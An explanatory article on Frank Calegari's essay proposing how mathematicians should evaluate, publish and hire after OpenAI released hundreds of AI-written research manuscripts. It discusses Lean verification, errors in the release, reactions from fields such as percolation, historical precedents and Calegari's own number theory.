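# Frank Calegari's proposals for judging mathematics in the age of AI

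## What did Calegari publish, and what prompted it?

*Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* is an essay by Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago. It appeared on 1 November 2026 as a guest post on *What's new*, mathematician Terence Tao's blog. Calegari argues that AI can now make groundbreaking contributions across much of mathematics, and that mathematicians should change how they publish, hire and teach as a result. His central proposal (the as-if rule, for short) is that they should judge every piece of mathematical work as if AI had helped to produce it. He was prompted to write the essay when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put more than 700 mathematics manuscripts online on 6 October, all written by a model that it had not released to the public.

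Tao, who teaches at UCLA, won the Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics, in 2006. In July 2026 he spoke about AI at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that he urged the field to ask philosophical questions about its goals and values. By the time Elisabeth Bumiller interviewed him for *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, he was doing very little mathematics himself.

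Since September, he has also published guest essays on AI on his blog. Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argued that the goal of academic mathematics is understanding, not answers, however useful they are. Tristan Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, declared that the race to be first to solve a famous open problem is over. Calegari agrees with much of this, but he spends more of his essay on how the profession decides who gets a job and what gets published.

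Calegari works mainly on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures that connects questions about whole numbers to the theory of highly symmetric functions. With George Boxer, Toby Gee and Vincent Pilloni, he proved that abelian surfaces over totally real fields are potentially modular. Abelian surfaces are two-dimensional analogues of elliptic curves, which were central to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. With Vesselin Dimitrov and Yunqing Tang, he proved the unbounded denominators conjecture, a decades-old question about the coefficients of modular forms. He grew up around the University of Melbourne, then home to many specialists in the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, and he says this early exposure to a second field helped his career a great deal. When he tells colleagues in harder-hit fields not to be sad, he speaks as someone whose own field was almost unaffected in October.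 By his account, the OpenAI papers made very little progress on the general problems of the Langlands program.

His proposals, in the summary by the Austrian site news.at, are these:

- Everyone evaluates a piece of work as if AI had helped to produce it. Authors have to explain why a result is interesting and how it connects with the rest of the subject.
- Journals give more weight to exposition (writing that makes mathematics understandable), to ideas and to context, and many of the papers that now go up on the server arXiv never reach publication. If editors cannot manage the change, mathematicians could give up journals altogether, at least for a while.
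- Hiring committees look less at the list of publications. They talk to the candidate, and they look for technical skill, breadth and a view of where mathematics should go.
- Students get a wider overview of the subject and more practice in explaining it, and seminars turn more on open questions.
- Mathematicians claim the results of AI systems as their own, since those results rest on thousands of years of human work, and do not leave the glory to technology entrepreneurs.

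### How mathematicians publish and get hired

A theorem is a statement that someone has proved, and a proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted starting points to that statement. A conjecture is a statement that looks true but has no proof. Some conjectures guide research in a field for decades, and whoever proves one becomes famous in that field.

Whoever finds a proof writes it up as a paper and usually posts it first on arXiv as a preprint, meaning that no journal has reviewed it yet. The server's moderators do not check proofs. Referees do that after the author submits the paper to a journal. They are other experts, unpaid and mostly anonymous, whom an editor asks to test whether the argument holds and advise whether the result matters enough for that journal. For major results this takes months or even years, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math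 Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Mathematicians all know the steep order of prestige among journals, and it matters because so few people can usefully read any given paper. A hiring committee may have nobody who works in the candidate's speciality, so it considers how many papers the candidate has published and in which journals. The same publication record, along with letters from outside experts, later weighs heavily in the decision on tenure, the permanent post that a young professor in the United States typically either wins or is denied after about six years. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, call this an "ownership culture", centred on publication records and on priority, the credit for being first.

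Mathematicians get credit for theorems, even when the theorem was not the hard part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis recalls a theorem of his own that he knew to be true as soon as he thought of it. Stating it was straightforward, and proving it would be too. The hard part was sensing that something of the kind should hold and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. A publication list records the theorem but not that work. This did little harm while a proof took a person months of skilled work, because a list of proofs was then decent evidence of skill.

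### What Lean certifies

Referees miss errors, and there may be nobody willing to referee a very long proof. Some mathematicians therefore use Lean, proof-assistant software that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, was working at Microsoft in 2013, where people used such tools to show that programs had no bugs. In an interview for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, he said that nobody there had imagined Fields medallists using the system. He added that when strangers now write to Tao claiming to have proved a conjecture, Tao tells them to check the proof in Lean first.

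A Lean user translates the definitions and the statement of the theorem into code, then the argument. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each step against a handful of logical axioms and rejects the proof if it finds a gap. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Lean can also check proofs too long for any human to read, which is how mathematicians could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some 17 million lines of Lean, in November 2026.

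For most of Lean's history, people translated proofs into it by hand, which was slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. According to de Moura, Buzzard laughed in April when someone asked whether AI would help, and a few months later AI did the job in 11 days. Matt Baker writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that he was about to write a blog post when he heard the news. He put it off, and a week later OpenAI's announcement on the Navier–Stokes equations interrupted him again.

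A pass from Lean means that the conclusion follows from the definitions as someone coded them, but not that those definitions capture what mathematicians had in mind. If a coder defines a kind of object so badly that no example of it can exist, Lean will accept any claim about "all" such objects. The code may also differ from the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that this had happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI allows that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is interesting, whether anyone understands it, or whether the author gave earlier work due credit. Calegari wants journals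 and committees to look at those things.

### The October release

OpenAI had already fallen out with many mathematicians in September. On the 7th, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. A day later, OpenAI announced the matching result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction and are the subject of a $1 million Millennium Prize problem. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the two men accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, and that the company denied it. That month, 28 Fields medallists signed an open letter about the gap between AI companies' goals and those of mathematicians. An independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and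 Artificial Intelligence, also formed to advise companies on how to publish such results.

After consulting the panel, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub on 6 October (the "October release"). They came from an internal evaluation in which the company gave the unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 "result families". According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can hold a principal result together with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. Some families settle an open problem, while others only make progress on one.

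That makes 372 problems solved or advanced out of about 4,000, a little over 9%. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so this figure is not the model's success rate. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants the company to also name the problems on which the model failed. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with them. *Scientific American* asked OpenAI about this and got no answer.

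The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well any fast algorithm can approximate the answers to many optimisation problems, and a resolution of the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. Another manuscript shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the primes are distributed, has no zeros in a region where there should be none if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

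Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Buckmaster points out that the Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, reportedly took 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours, at an estimated cost in the millions. Committees could treat such an expensive proof as an exception, but any department might soon see candidates with results that took no more computing than these.

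The first corrections came within a day, on 7 October, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and stating hypotheses more clearly, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which draws on the watchdog site Retraction Watch. OpenAI credits its internal audit with catching the mistakes, while some later reports credit outside experts. Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that one error had spread through several manuscripts, and thought the company should have announced the Lean-checked ones first.

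Reports give different totals. The usual figure of 722 is the count on the day of release. Aditya Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, gives 719, which excludes the three withdrawn. The 721 in news.at comes from OpenAI's index some weeks later. OpenAI keeps revising the repository, so a difference of one may not mean much.

According to the repository, about 42% of the main results have Lean code. If each of the 372 families has one main result, that is about 156 results. The percentage does not apply to the 722 manuscripts, since one family often holds several. More than half of the main results therefore had no complete machine check, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who put the unverified part at around 50%. OpenAI has promised to keep adding formal proofs, so later counts should be higher.

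### What Calegari made of the papers

Calegari calls the release "a watershed in the history of mathematics" and writes that the papers contain "some tremendous ideas". He also says that they are "atrociously written", that they don't credit earlier work in the way the community expects, and that some of them are wrong.

Others share Calegari's view of the ideas. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin has worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009 and spent most of October studying OpenAI's proof. In a talk abstract carried by Planet Musings (2026), she identifies a new way of constructing a code as the main innovation and says other ingredients are of independent interest. She also notes that the write-up is not especially readable. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University was blunter, saying that some of the texts were AI slop and that he would probably have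 deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University had a colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and has promised better explanations and citations in future releases. This only partly answers the criticism that the manuscripts are badly written, because someone still has to read them. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Buzzard went through thirty manuscripts close to his speciality in number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean check.

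The three withdrawals confirm the charge of error, but it is unclear how many errors remain. Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean. The evidence on attribution is more mixed. In August, two months before the release, Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported complaints about earlier OpenAI papers. One critic, Fournier-Facio, argued that a company doing high-level research should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. However, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought that the October manuscripts he looked at cited other authors better. Calegari gives no examples of poor attribution, so his complaint is hard to test against Pasten's impression.

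The Association for Human Mathematics drew harsher conclusions from the same facts, calling the release a display of power and asking mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Calegari thinks such effort is better spent on hiring, publishing and training because, he writes, mathematicians have far more control over these than over "the behavior of trillion-dollar companies".

Mathematicians also faced a problem within their own profession that boycotting OpenAI's researchers would not solve. On 12 October the blog *Proofs and Prompts* received an essay from an anonymous tenure-track mathematician, which Planet Musings (2026) reposted. The writer had solved so many open problems in one month with GPT Pro, which anyone could buy, that the usual incentives favoured releasing ten papers that semester, "which is clearly wrong". The writer had asked colleagues what research would now count towards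 tenure, but some did not see why the question arose, and the famous mathematicians writing about AI mostly discussed what mathematics is for. The writer ended by asking for someone to propose new rules. Calegari's proposals appeared twenty days after the blog received the essay.

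## Does a field end when its central problems are solved?

The October release also hit Hugo Duminil-Copin hard, although he won the Fields Medal in 2022 and, unlike the anonymous writer on *Proofs and Prompts*, has no worries about tenure. He studies percolation, which began as a model of water seeping through porous stone. The model can be described as an endless grid of pipes, each open with the same probability and otherwise blocked. If the probability is low, water poured in at one point soon gets stuck. Above a certain threshold, the open pipes form an infinite network, and the water can spread through it forever. The hard questions are about what happens at or near the threshold, and physicists care about the answers because a heated magnet loses its magnetism in a similarly abrupt way.

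On 8 October, in *100 reactions to 100 solutions*, on the same blog, Duminil-Copin wrote that he had expected to see a few of his problems on OpenAI's list, but the company claimed to have proved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public, in talks, articles or grant proposals. "Not all at once," he wrote. "Not with such nonchalance." According to the French magazine Revue21, he told the radio station France Inter that he had cried and woken his daughter, and that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field. Jagran Josh's *‘Annihilated My Research Area’* counts 16 questions in the release that he had been working on for years.

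Some mathematicians had been dreading something like this since September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Cédric Villani, another French Fields medallist, spoke then of an end-of-history mood. That month, Richard Schwartz of Brown University posted a short story on his website about a mathematician in 2035 whose department has shrunk to an "AI group" whose job is to decipher the obscure texts an AI system occasionally publishes. The mathematician learns that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved with a prompt from an influencer who admits to understanding none of it. Revue21 points out that the real proof came only about two months after the story was posted, almost a decade earlier than Schwartz had imagined.

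Calegari writes that many of his colleagues feel the subject they love is being "hollowed out", a feeling he thinks comes from misunderstanding what a central problem is. Mathematicians call problems central because they mark "the most natural boundaries of our understanding", and solving one opens new areas to explore. Even if OpenAI had solved every problem in the Langlands program, he says, concluding that it had "solved number theory" would be as naive as saying that the periodic table solved chemistry.

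The comparison with the periodic table is good but limited. Chemists still had plenty of work after Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements in 1869. They used the gaps in his table to work out which elements to look for, and most of chemistry is about what elements do in combination. But chemists could understand the table, which fitted on one page and helped them guess how unfamiliar substances would behave. A proof that nobody understands settles whether a statement is true, but perhaps does little else.

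### What the release left alone

The problems of the Langlands program in which Calegari saw "barely a dent" go by the names of reciprocity and functoriality. An example gives the flavour of reciprocity. Take the equation y² + y = x³ − x² and a prime number p, and count the pairs (x, y) that solve it when only remainders after division by p matter. For the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, there are 4, 4, 4 and 9 solutions. Now take an infinite product that seems to have nothing to do with the equation:

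q · (1 − q)²(1 − q¹¹)² · (1 − q²)²(1 − q²²)² · (1 − q³)²(1 − q³³)² · …

Multiplying out the product gives coefficients of −2, −1, 1 and −2 for q², q³, q⁵ and q⁷. Subtracting each coefficient from its prime gives 4, 4, 4 and 9 again. This works for every prime. The product is a modular form, one of the highly symmetric functions that the Langlands program is about.

Reciprocity is the conjecture that such matches hold widely, including for far more complicated equations and functions. Functoriality is the conjecture that a systematic rule can turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Mathematicians have proved many cases of both, and Calegari's theorem on abelian surfaces is a case of reciprocity. The general conjectures are still open, and nobody knows how to prove them.

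His remark is about two very general conjectures. It does not imply that OpenAI's model was weak at number theory or that the release as a whole was modest. In number theory, the model produced the result on the zeros of the zeta function. The blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, cites a count by Proof of Atlas that the release included 90 of the top 500 open problems in all of mathematics.

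Calegari seems aware that it is easier to be calm when your own field's central problems are still unsolved. He looked for fields that were "harder hit", found Duminil-Copin's lament, and asked himself how he would answer it. He admits that he can't say much about percolation, and offers a piece of history instead.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries, which are moves that leave an object looking the same. You can undo any move in the group, and two moves in a row amount to another move in the group. A regular hexagon has six rotations, through multiples of 60 degrees (counting the one that does nothing). You can produce all six by combining half-turns with third-turns, so this group breaks down into a group of two moves and a group of three. The five rotations of a regular pentagon do not break down this way, because five is prime.

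Mathematicians call a group simple if it cannot be broken down further. More exactly, apart from the group that consists of doing nothing, it contains no smaller group that you can collapse to a single element and still have a group. Some simple groups are much richer than the pentagon's. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron, the solid with 20 triangular faces, form the smallest simple group in which the order of the moves matters.

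Every finite group is built out of simple ones, and the same group always has the same simple pieces, just as a whole number always has the same prime factors. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, and therefore of the building blocks of all finite symmetry. It consists of the groups of prime size, such as the group of rotations of a pentagon, two further kinds of infinite family, and 26 exceptions that belong to none of these families. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

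In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein proposed a 16-step programme for proving that the list was complete. Group theorists carried it out much faster than most of them had expected, and in 1983 Gorenstein announced that they had finished. The proof filled more than 10,000 pages across several hundred journal articles by around a hundred authors.

But they had not finished, and for two decades mathematicians cited a theorem that nobody had fully proved. One case concerned the "quasithin" groups, which are small in a certain technical sense. Geoffrey Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages on them, but it was incomplete and he never published it. In 2004, Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published two volumes, about 1,200 pages in all, that closed the gap.

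Gorenstein had meanwhile begun a second proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. They wanted to set out the whole argument in order in one place, so that readers would have to take less on trust from scattered papers. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. Lyons and Solomon continued, later joined by Inna Capdeboscq, and published the tenth volume in 2023, with more still to write. The complete work should come to about 5,000 pages. Calegari wants mathematicians to do the same for the October manuscripts, which he compares to a copy of the classification run off on an old duplicating machine, slightly smudged, and scattered over the floor of a group theorist's office in 1970.

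### Why did people leave?

Calegari calls the classification a huge success that was also a failure. He writes that after the famous problem was solved, much of the interest in the subject cooled and mathematicians mostly went elsewhere. He apologises to his friends in group theory for saying this and gives no figures to support it.

The history of the proof itself offers some evidence for him. The quasithin gap in one of the largest theorems in mathematics took two decades to close. In 2015 Stephen Ornes reported in *Scientific American* that the few people who understood the whole proof were getting old, and were hurrying to write it down properly before it was lost with them. A field that still attracted many young people would not have had that problem.

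Calegari gives the obvious cause, that there was no longer a great prize to win, but it is probably not the only one. The proof was also extremely hard to learn, since students had to get through thousands of pages of technical papers. And most mathematicians had no reason to try, because they could use the theorem without knowing the proof. To prove something about all finite groups, they could often reduce the question to simple groups and then go down the list. This was very useful to people in other fields, but it did not bring them into the study of simple groups.

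Questions about finite groups remained, because a list of the simple groups doesn't show how many ways they can be combined. Every group with 1,024 elements is built from ten copies of the smallest simple group, which has two elements, and there are more than 49 billion such groups. The comparison with the periodic table holds up well here, since a list of the elements doesn't show how many compounds they can form.

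In 1978 John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient of an important modular function, is one more than 196,883, the smallest number of dimensions in which the Monster group can act non-trivially as a group of symmetries. John Conway and Simon Norton turned this and many similar coincidences into a precise conjecture, and Richard Borcherds won a Fields Medal in 1998 largely for proving it. Even so, Calegari recalls that Conway's favourite question was still why the Monster exists at all, which nobody could have asked before group theorists had found the Monster.

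The precedent supports Calegari's claim that a subject is not exhausted when its central problem is solved. It is much less reassuring for Duminil-Copin, because people left the field anyway, and good questions are of little use to a field if nobody works on them. The comparison with October is also less favourable than it looks, because the group theorists of 1983 had written the proof themselves, so about a hundred people each understood some part of it. They could also move to other fields whose main problems were still unsolved. If AI systems solve the main problems of many fields at once, mathematicians will have fewer fields to move to.

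Calegari says that tidying up the proofs would be "a fairly thankless task" if that were all there was to do, but that mathematicians also have a duty not to declare a subject finished. He tells those who miss the winding paths that a machine has bypassed that the paths still exist and someone should look for them. He wants departments to reward this work when they hire.

It is unclear whether people will want to work through problems whose answers are already known. Naomi Sweeting, a 29-year-old mathematician at MIT who joined the Association for Human Mathematics early on, told Revue21 that for her the essence of mathematics is banging your head against a wall for months. She said she wants to understand how to reach an answer, not to have the answer itself. In principle she can still do that with a problem that a machine has solved, but a young mathematician also needs credit for those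 months of work, and at present reaching a known answer earns little.

### Thurston and the foliations

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, described how his work led other mathematicians to leave a field. He started out in the 1970s with foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. The subject was fashionable, and he quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that established exactly which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to stay away because Thurston was cleaning the subject out. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

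Thurston did not think he had exhausted the field. Many interesting questions remained, and he believed that neighbouring subjects would have progressed faster if more people had stayed. He thought people had left for two other reasons. He had written his papers in a dense style for readers who already shared his background, so newcomers found the main proofs very hard to learn. He had also assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand things for themselves. They also needed to prove theorems of their own, because that was how the profession gave credit.

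Thurston took a different approach to his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. He put much of his effort into explaining his way of thinking and the background that others would need, and he left them plenty to prove. The field grew. Its central problem was his geometrization conjecture, which includes the Poincaré conjecture, and Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002 and 2003. Specialists stayed in the field, and many worked on another of Thurston's big questions, which Ian Agol settled in 2012. Calegari has reason to know this history, because the specialists he grew up among in Melbourne included many of Thurston's students.

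Similarly, in number theory, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and a method he developed with Richard Taylor kept number theorists busy for the next thirty years. Calegari's theorem on abelian surfaces comes out of that work. He could have used this history as his precedent instead of the finite simple groups, and it would have been more encouraging.

These cases suggest that people leave a field when they can't learn the new proofs or can't get credit for what remains, and not simply because someone has solved the main problem. This helps Calegari's argument, since mathematicians can change both conditions. But the October manuscripts, as they stand, are at least as hard to read as Thurston's early papers and leave very little credit for anyone else. And no one understands their proofs as Thurston understood his, so no one can pass on that understanding as he did the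 second time.

### Are good problems running out?

Terence Tao, who hosted the essay, has raised a different worry. On 8 September, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", so that they may become scarce. Good problems can run out even though anyone can invent as many problems as they like, which Tao compares to a country running short of drinking water while surrounded by sea. For instance, nobody has worked out the digit of pi in position 10 to the power 10¹⁰, but there is no reason to think that anyone would learn anything by doing so. A good problem has to teach people something, and be neither too easy nor completely out of reach of existing methods.

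Tao thinks AI makes such problems harder to find because it flattens the differences in difficulty that mathematicians used to guide their work. AI still cannot solve some problems, but nobody can say where they begin, because the technology changes too fast and AI companies do not publish their failures. Andrew Sutherland has asked OpenAI to name the problems its model could not solve, and such a list would help.

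Tao also thinks promising problems have become so valuable that people may stop sharing them. Even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has time to develop. Mathematicians would then have good reason to keep their best ideas to themselves, and that would undo centuries of open science.

Calegari can reply that the stock of problems renews itself, since many new problems come from solved ones, as Conway's question about the Monster came from the classification. Tao would accept part of this. In *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, Tao (2026) says that most problems at the frontier are still unsolved even after massive computation, and that the frontier will always expand. But he also calls problem-solving a stand-in for more valuable long-term goals, one that worked while proofs were scarce but no longer does. He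 expects plenty of problems but doubts that mathematicians will keep learning enough from the solutions to know which problem to try next.

Two days after the thread on drinking water, Tao (2026) wrote that mathematicians say their goal is to solve a given problem, but on the way they play, take detours and find new targets. An AI system aimed at the stated goal has no incentive to take this slower route, so the exploration gets lost. This is a serious difficulty for Calegari, who needs people to find new areas to explore after AI has solved a field's central problems. "Of course, this takes time," Calegari concedes, and secrecy or another wave of AI proofs could use up that time.

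On 20 November, nineteen days after the essay appeared, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, number theory's most famous open problem. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. Tao admired the progress, but a column in The New Indian Express quotes him as saying that people had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it. He compared it to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits but leaves the landscape barren.

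Alpöge's own account suggests that the proof does contain new mathematics. His announcement, reprinted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry a function with one kind of symmetry over to another kind. That is close to functoriality, and so to Calegari's own field. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously. He understands why people might feel that this is an end, and says that he too has lost a guiding light, but he calls it a dawn. If he is right, Tao's complaint applies to the proof in its first days, when it existed only as Lean code, and may not apply for long.

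An earlier case shows that mathematicians can still make discoveries in an area after AI has extracted results from it. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made a large advance on a related problem. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine then confirmed the advance by a different and more intuitive route, went further, and learned something new about how the primes are distributed. In Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*, he compared using AI to bringing big machines to an archaeological site. The machines get the treasure out, whereas people dig carefully because they want to know how it came to be there. Lamzouri could do this work because he was already an expert in that part of number theory. If students are now told to avoid the field, as they once were with foliations, there will be fewer people like him in twenty years.

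## Why does Calegari tell mathematicians to be more ambitious?

Calegari advises people tempted to give up on their field to aim higher. According to news.at, he writes that an experienced mathematician who fears being overtaken by AI is simply not ambitious enough.

A mathematician exploring a subject eventually reaches a statement that ought to be true and that everything further along depends on. Mathematicians who can't prove it usually stay there, perhaps for years, proving special cases. Calegari calls this a straitjacket and hopes that AI will free people from "the first natural conjecture they cannot prove". If a machine can settle the conjecture, or show within a day that a speculative idea fails, people can try many more ideas. Breadth and bold questions then become more rewarding, and choosing a worthwhile problem may come to matter more than producing the proof.

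Proofs have certainly become easier to produce. Etingof and Gerovitch wrote on 5 October, the day before OpenAI's release, that language models could produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour. It is less obvious what mathematicians should do with these proofs, and Calegari answers with an example from his own life.

### What is ζ(3)?

Since he was 15, Calegari has wanted to know what ζ(3) is. It is the sum of the reciprocals of the cubes:

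ζ(3) = 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + … ≈ 1.2020569

In the 1730s Leonhard Euler showed that the same sum with squares in place of cubes is exactly π²/6. He later found similar formulas for all other even powers, but never one for cubes. As a boy, Calegari dreamed of finding the formula that Euler had missed.

In 1978 the French mathematician Roger Apéry, then in his sixties, announced a proof that ζ(3) is irrational, that is, not a ratio of two whole numbers. If ζ(3) were equal to p/q, any other fraction with denominator N would differ from it by at least 1/(qN), because the difference would be a non-zero whole number divided by qN. Apéry found a sequence of fractions approaching ζ(3) that begins 6/5, 351/292, 62531/52020, and the third already matches ζ(3) to eight decimal places. In the long run, each step shrinks the error by a factor of about 1,154, while the denominator grows by a factor of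 at most about 682. Whatever q is, the error eventually falls below 1/(qN), so ζ(3) cannot equal p/q.

Apéry's proof that ζ(3) is irrational has inspired Calegari for more than 30 years, but not because of that conclusion. He calls irrationality a "mere shadow" of the interesting problem, which concerns periods. A period is, roughly, the value of an integral built entirely from polynomials with rational coefficients. For example, π is the area of the region where x² + y² is at most 1. And ζ(3) is the integral of 1/(1 − xyz) over the cube where x, y and z each run from 0 to 1. Expanding the fraction as 1 + xyz + (xyz)² + … and integrating term by term gives 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, which is ζ(3).

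Alexander Grothendieck conjectured, in effect, that whenever some combination of periods equals zero, there is a geometric reason for it. The geometric objects behind ζ(3) and its relatives are called mixed Tate motives, and mathematicians such as Don Zagier, Alexander Goncharov and Francis Brown have worked out a great deal about them. Nothing in the structure of these motives would explain an equation linking ζ(3) to π. If Grothendieck was right, Euler found no formula for ζ(3) like the ones he found for even powers because none exists. Apéry ruled out equations of the form q · ζ(3) = p, whereas the conjecture would rule out every polynomial equation between ζ(3) and π with rational coefficients.

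Calegari thinks that Apéry's proof also gives a first glimpse of an unknown connection between G-functions and arithmetic. A G-function is a power series that solves a linear differential equation and whose coefficients don't grow too fast, either in size or in their denominators. Few differential equations have such solutions, and those that do seem to come from geometry. The denominators of Apéry's fractions come from the whole numbers 1, 5, 73, 1445, …, which are the coefficients of the G-function 1 + 5x + 73x² + 1445x³ + …. Each number is computed from the previous two by a rule that ends with division by a cube. The result is always a whole number, though there is no obvious reason why it should be.

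He has followed this clue in his own research. In 2005 he proved the irrationality of two counterparts of ζ(3) in the 2-adic and 3-adic numbers, where two numbers count as close if a high power of 2 or 3 divides their difference. In 2024, with Vesselin Dimitrov and Yunqing Tang, he proved that another sum is irrational:

1 − 1/4 + 1/16 − 1/25 + 1/49 − 1/64 + … ≈ 0.7813

The denominators are the squares of the numbers that 3 does not divide. Zagier had found fractions like Apéry's for this sum, but they approach it too slowly for the same argument to work. Calegari, Dimitrov and Tang looked at whole power series instead. They proved a limit on how many independent series of a certain kind can exist, and showed that there would be too many if the sum were rational. They had developed an earlier form of this limit to prove the unbounded denominators conjecture, a problem that looked quite different.

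### Spaces built from numbers

The sum in that theorem also appears in geometry. Multiplied by 3√3/2, it gives about 2.03, the volume of the space around a figure-eight knot in its natural hyperbolic geometry. In hyperbolic geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. A hyperbolic three-manifold is a three-dimensional space that has this geometry around every point, though it may close up on itself in complicated ways.

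Calegari's second example is about three-manifolds that come from number systems. The construction starts with the ordinary fractions and adds the square root of a negative number, such as √−2. These numbers are used to build a quaternion algebra, a larger system in which the order of multiplication matters. Some elements of the algebra act as rigid motions of hyperbolic space, and treating two points as the same whenever one of these motions carries one to the other folds the space into a manifold. Calegari is interested in the algebras that allow division by everything except zero, because their manifolds are finite and have no edges. Each choice of square root gives many such algebras, and each algebra produces a family of related manifolds.

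Topologists, who study the shapes of spaces, therefore get an endless supply of examples from arithmetic. Number theorists benefit too, since the shapes of these manifolds carry information about functions in the Langlands program. But Calegari says it is hard to be an expert in both subjects, let alone pursue a crazy idea that combines them.

He did so himself in 2006 with the topologist Nathan Dunfield. Daryl Cooper had asked about closed hyperbolic three-manifolds in which an observer at any point sees ordinary hyperbolic space for a long distance in every direction. He wanted to know whether such a manifold must contain a loop that never bounds a surface, however many times you go round it. Calegari and Dunfield described a series of manifolds, built from √−2, in which that distance keeps growing but no such loop exists. Their argument assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis and an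 unproved piece of the Langlands program. Nigel Boston and Jordan Ellenberg soon proved the same result without either assumption, using only group theory.

Calegari's work with Dunfield is a good example of doing mathematics without having to prove every step first. They assumed two conjectures they could not prove, and their result was interesting enough for others to prove it without those assumptions. The work also took people from several fields, and Calegari thinks AI gives mathematicians an "amazing opportunity" to become broader.

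There is some evidence that AI helps mathematicians learn techniques from other fields. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, is one of more than 20 mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, which covers the July congress in Philadelphia. He once had to read a 500-page textbook to borrow a tool from another field, without knowing whether it would help. Now AI points him to the results he needs, and he feels more motivated when he reads them. Learning techniques from unfamiliar areas was the most common use of AI that the reporter heard about.

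Physicists have gone further. In a post carried by Planet Musings, Matt Strassler describes how Matt Schwartz of Harvard used Claude to solve new classes of integrals that matter in particle physics. Schwartz then used AI to find other sciences where the same integrals appear, and worked with experts in those fields on dozens of projects. Strassler thinks this would have been impossible before the middle of 2026.

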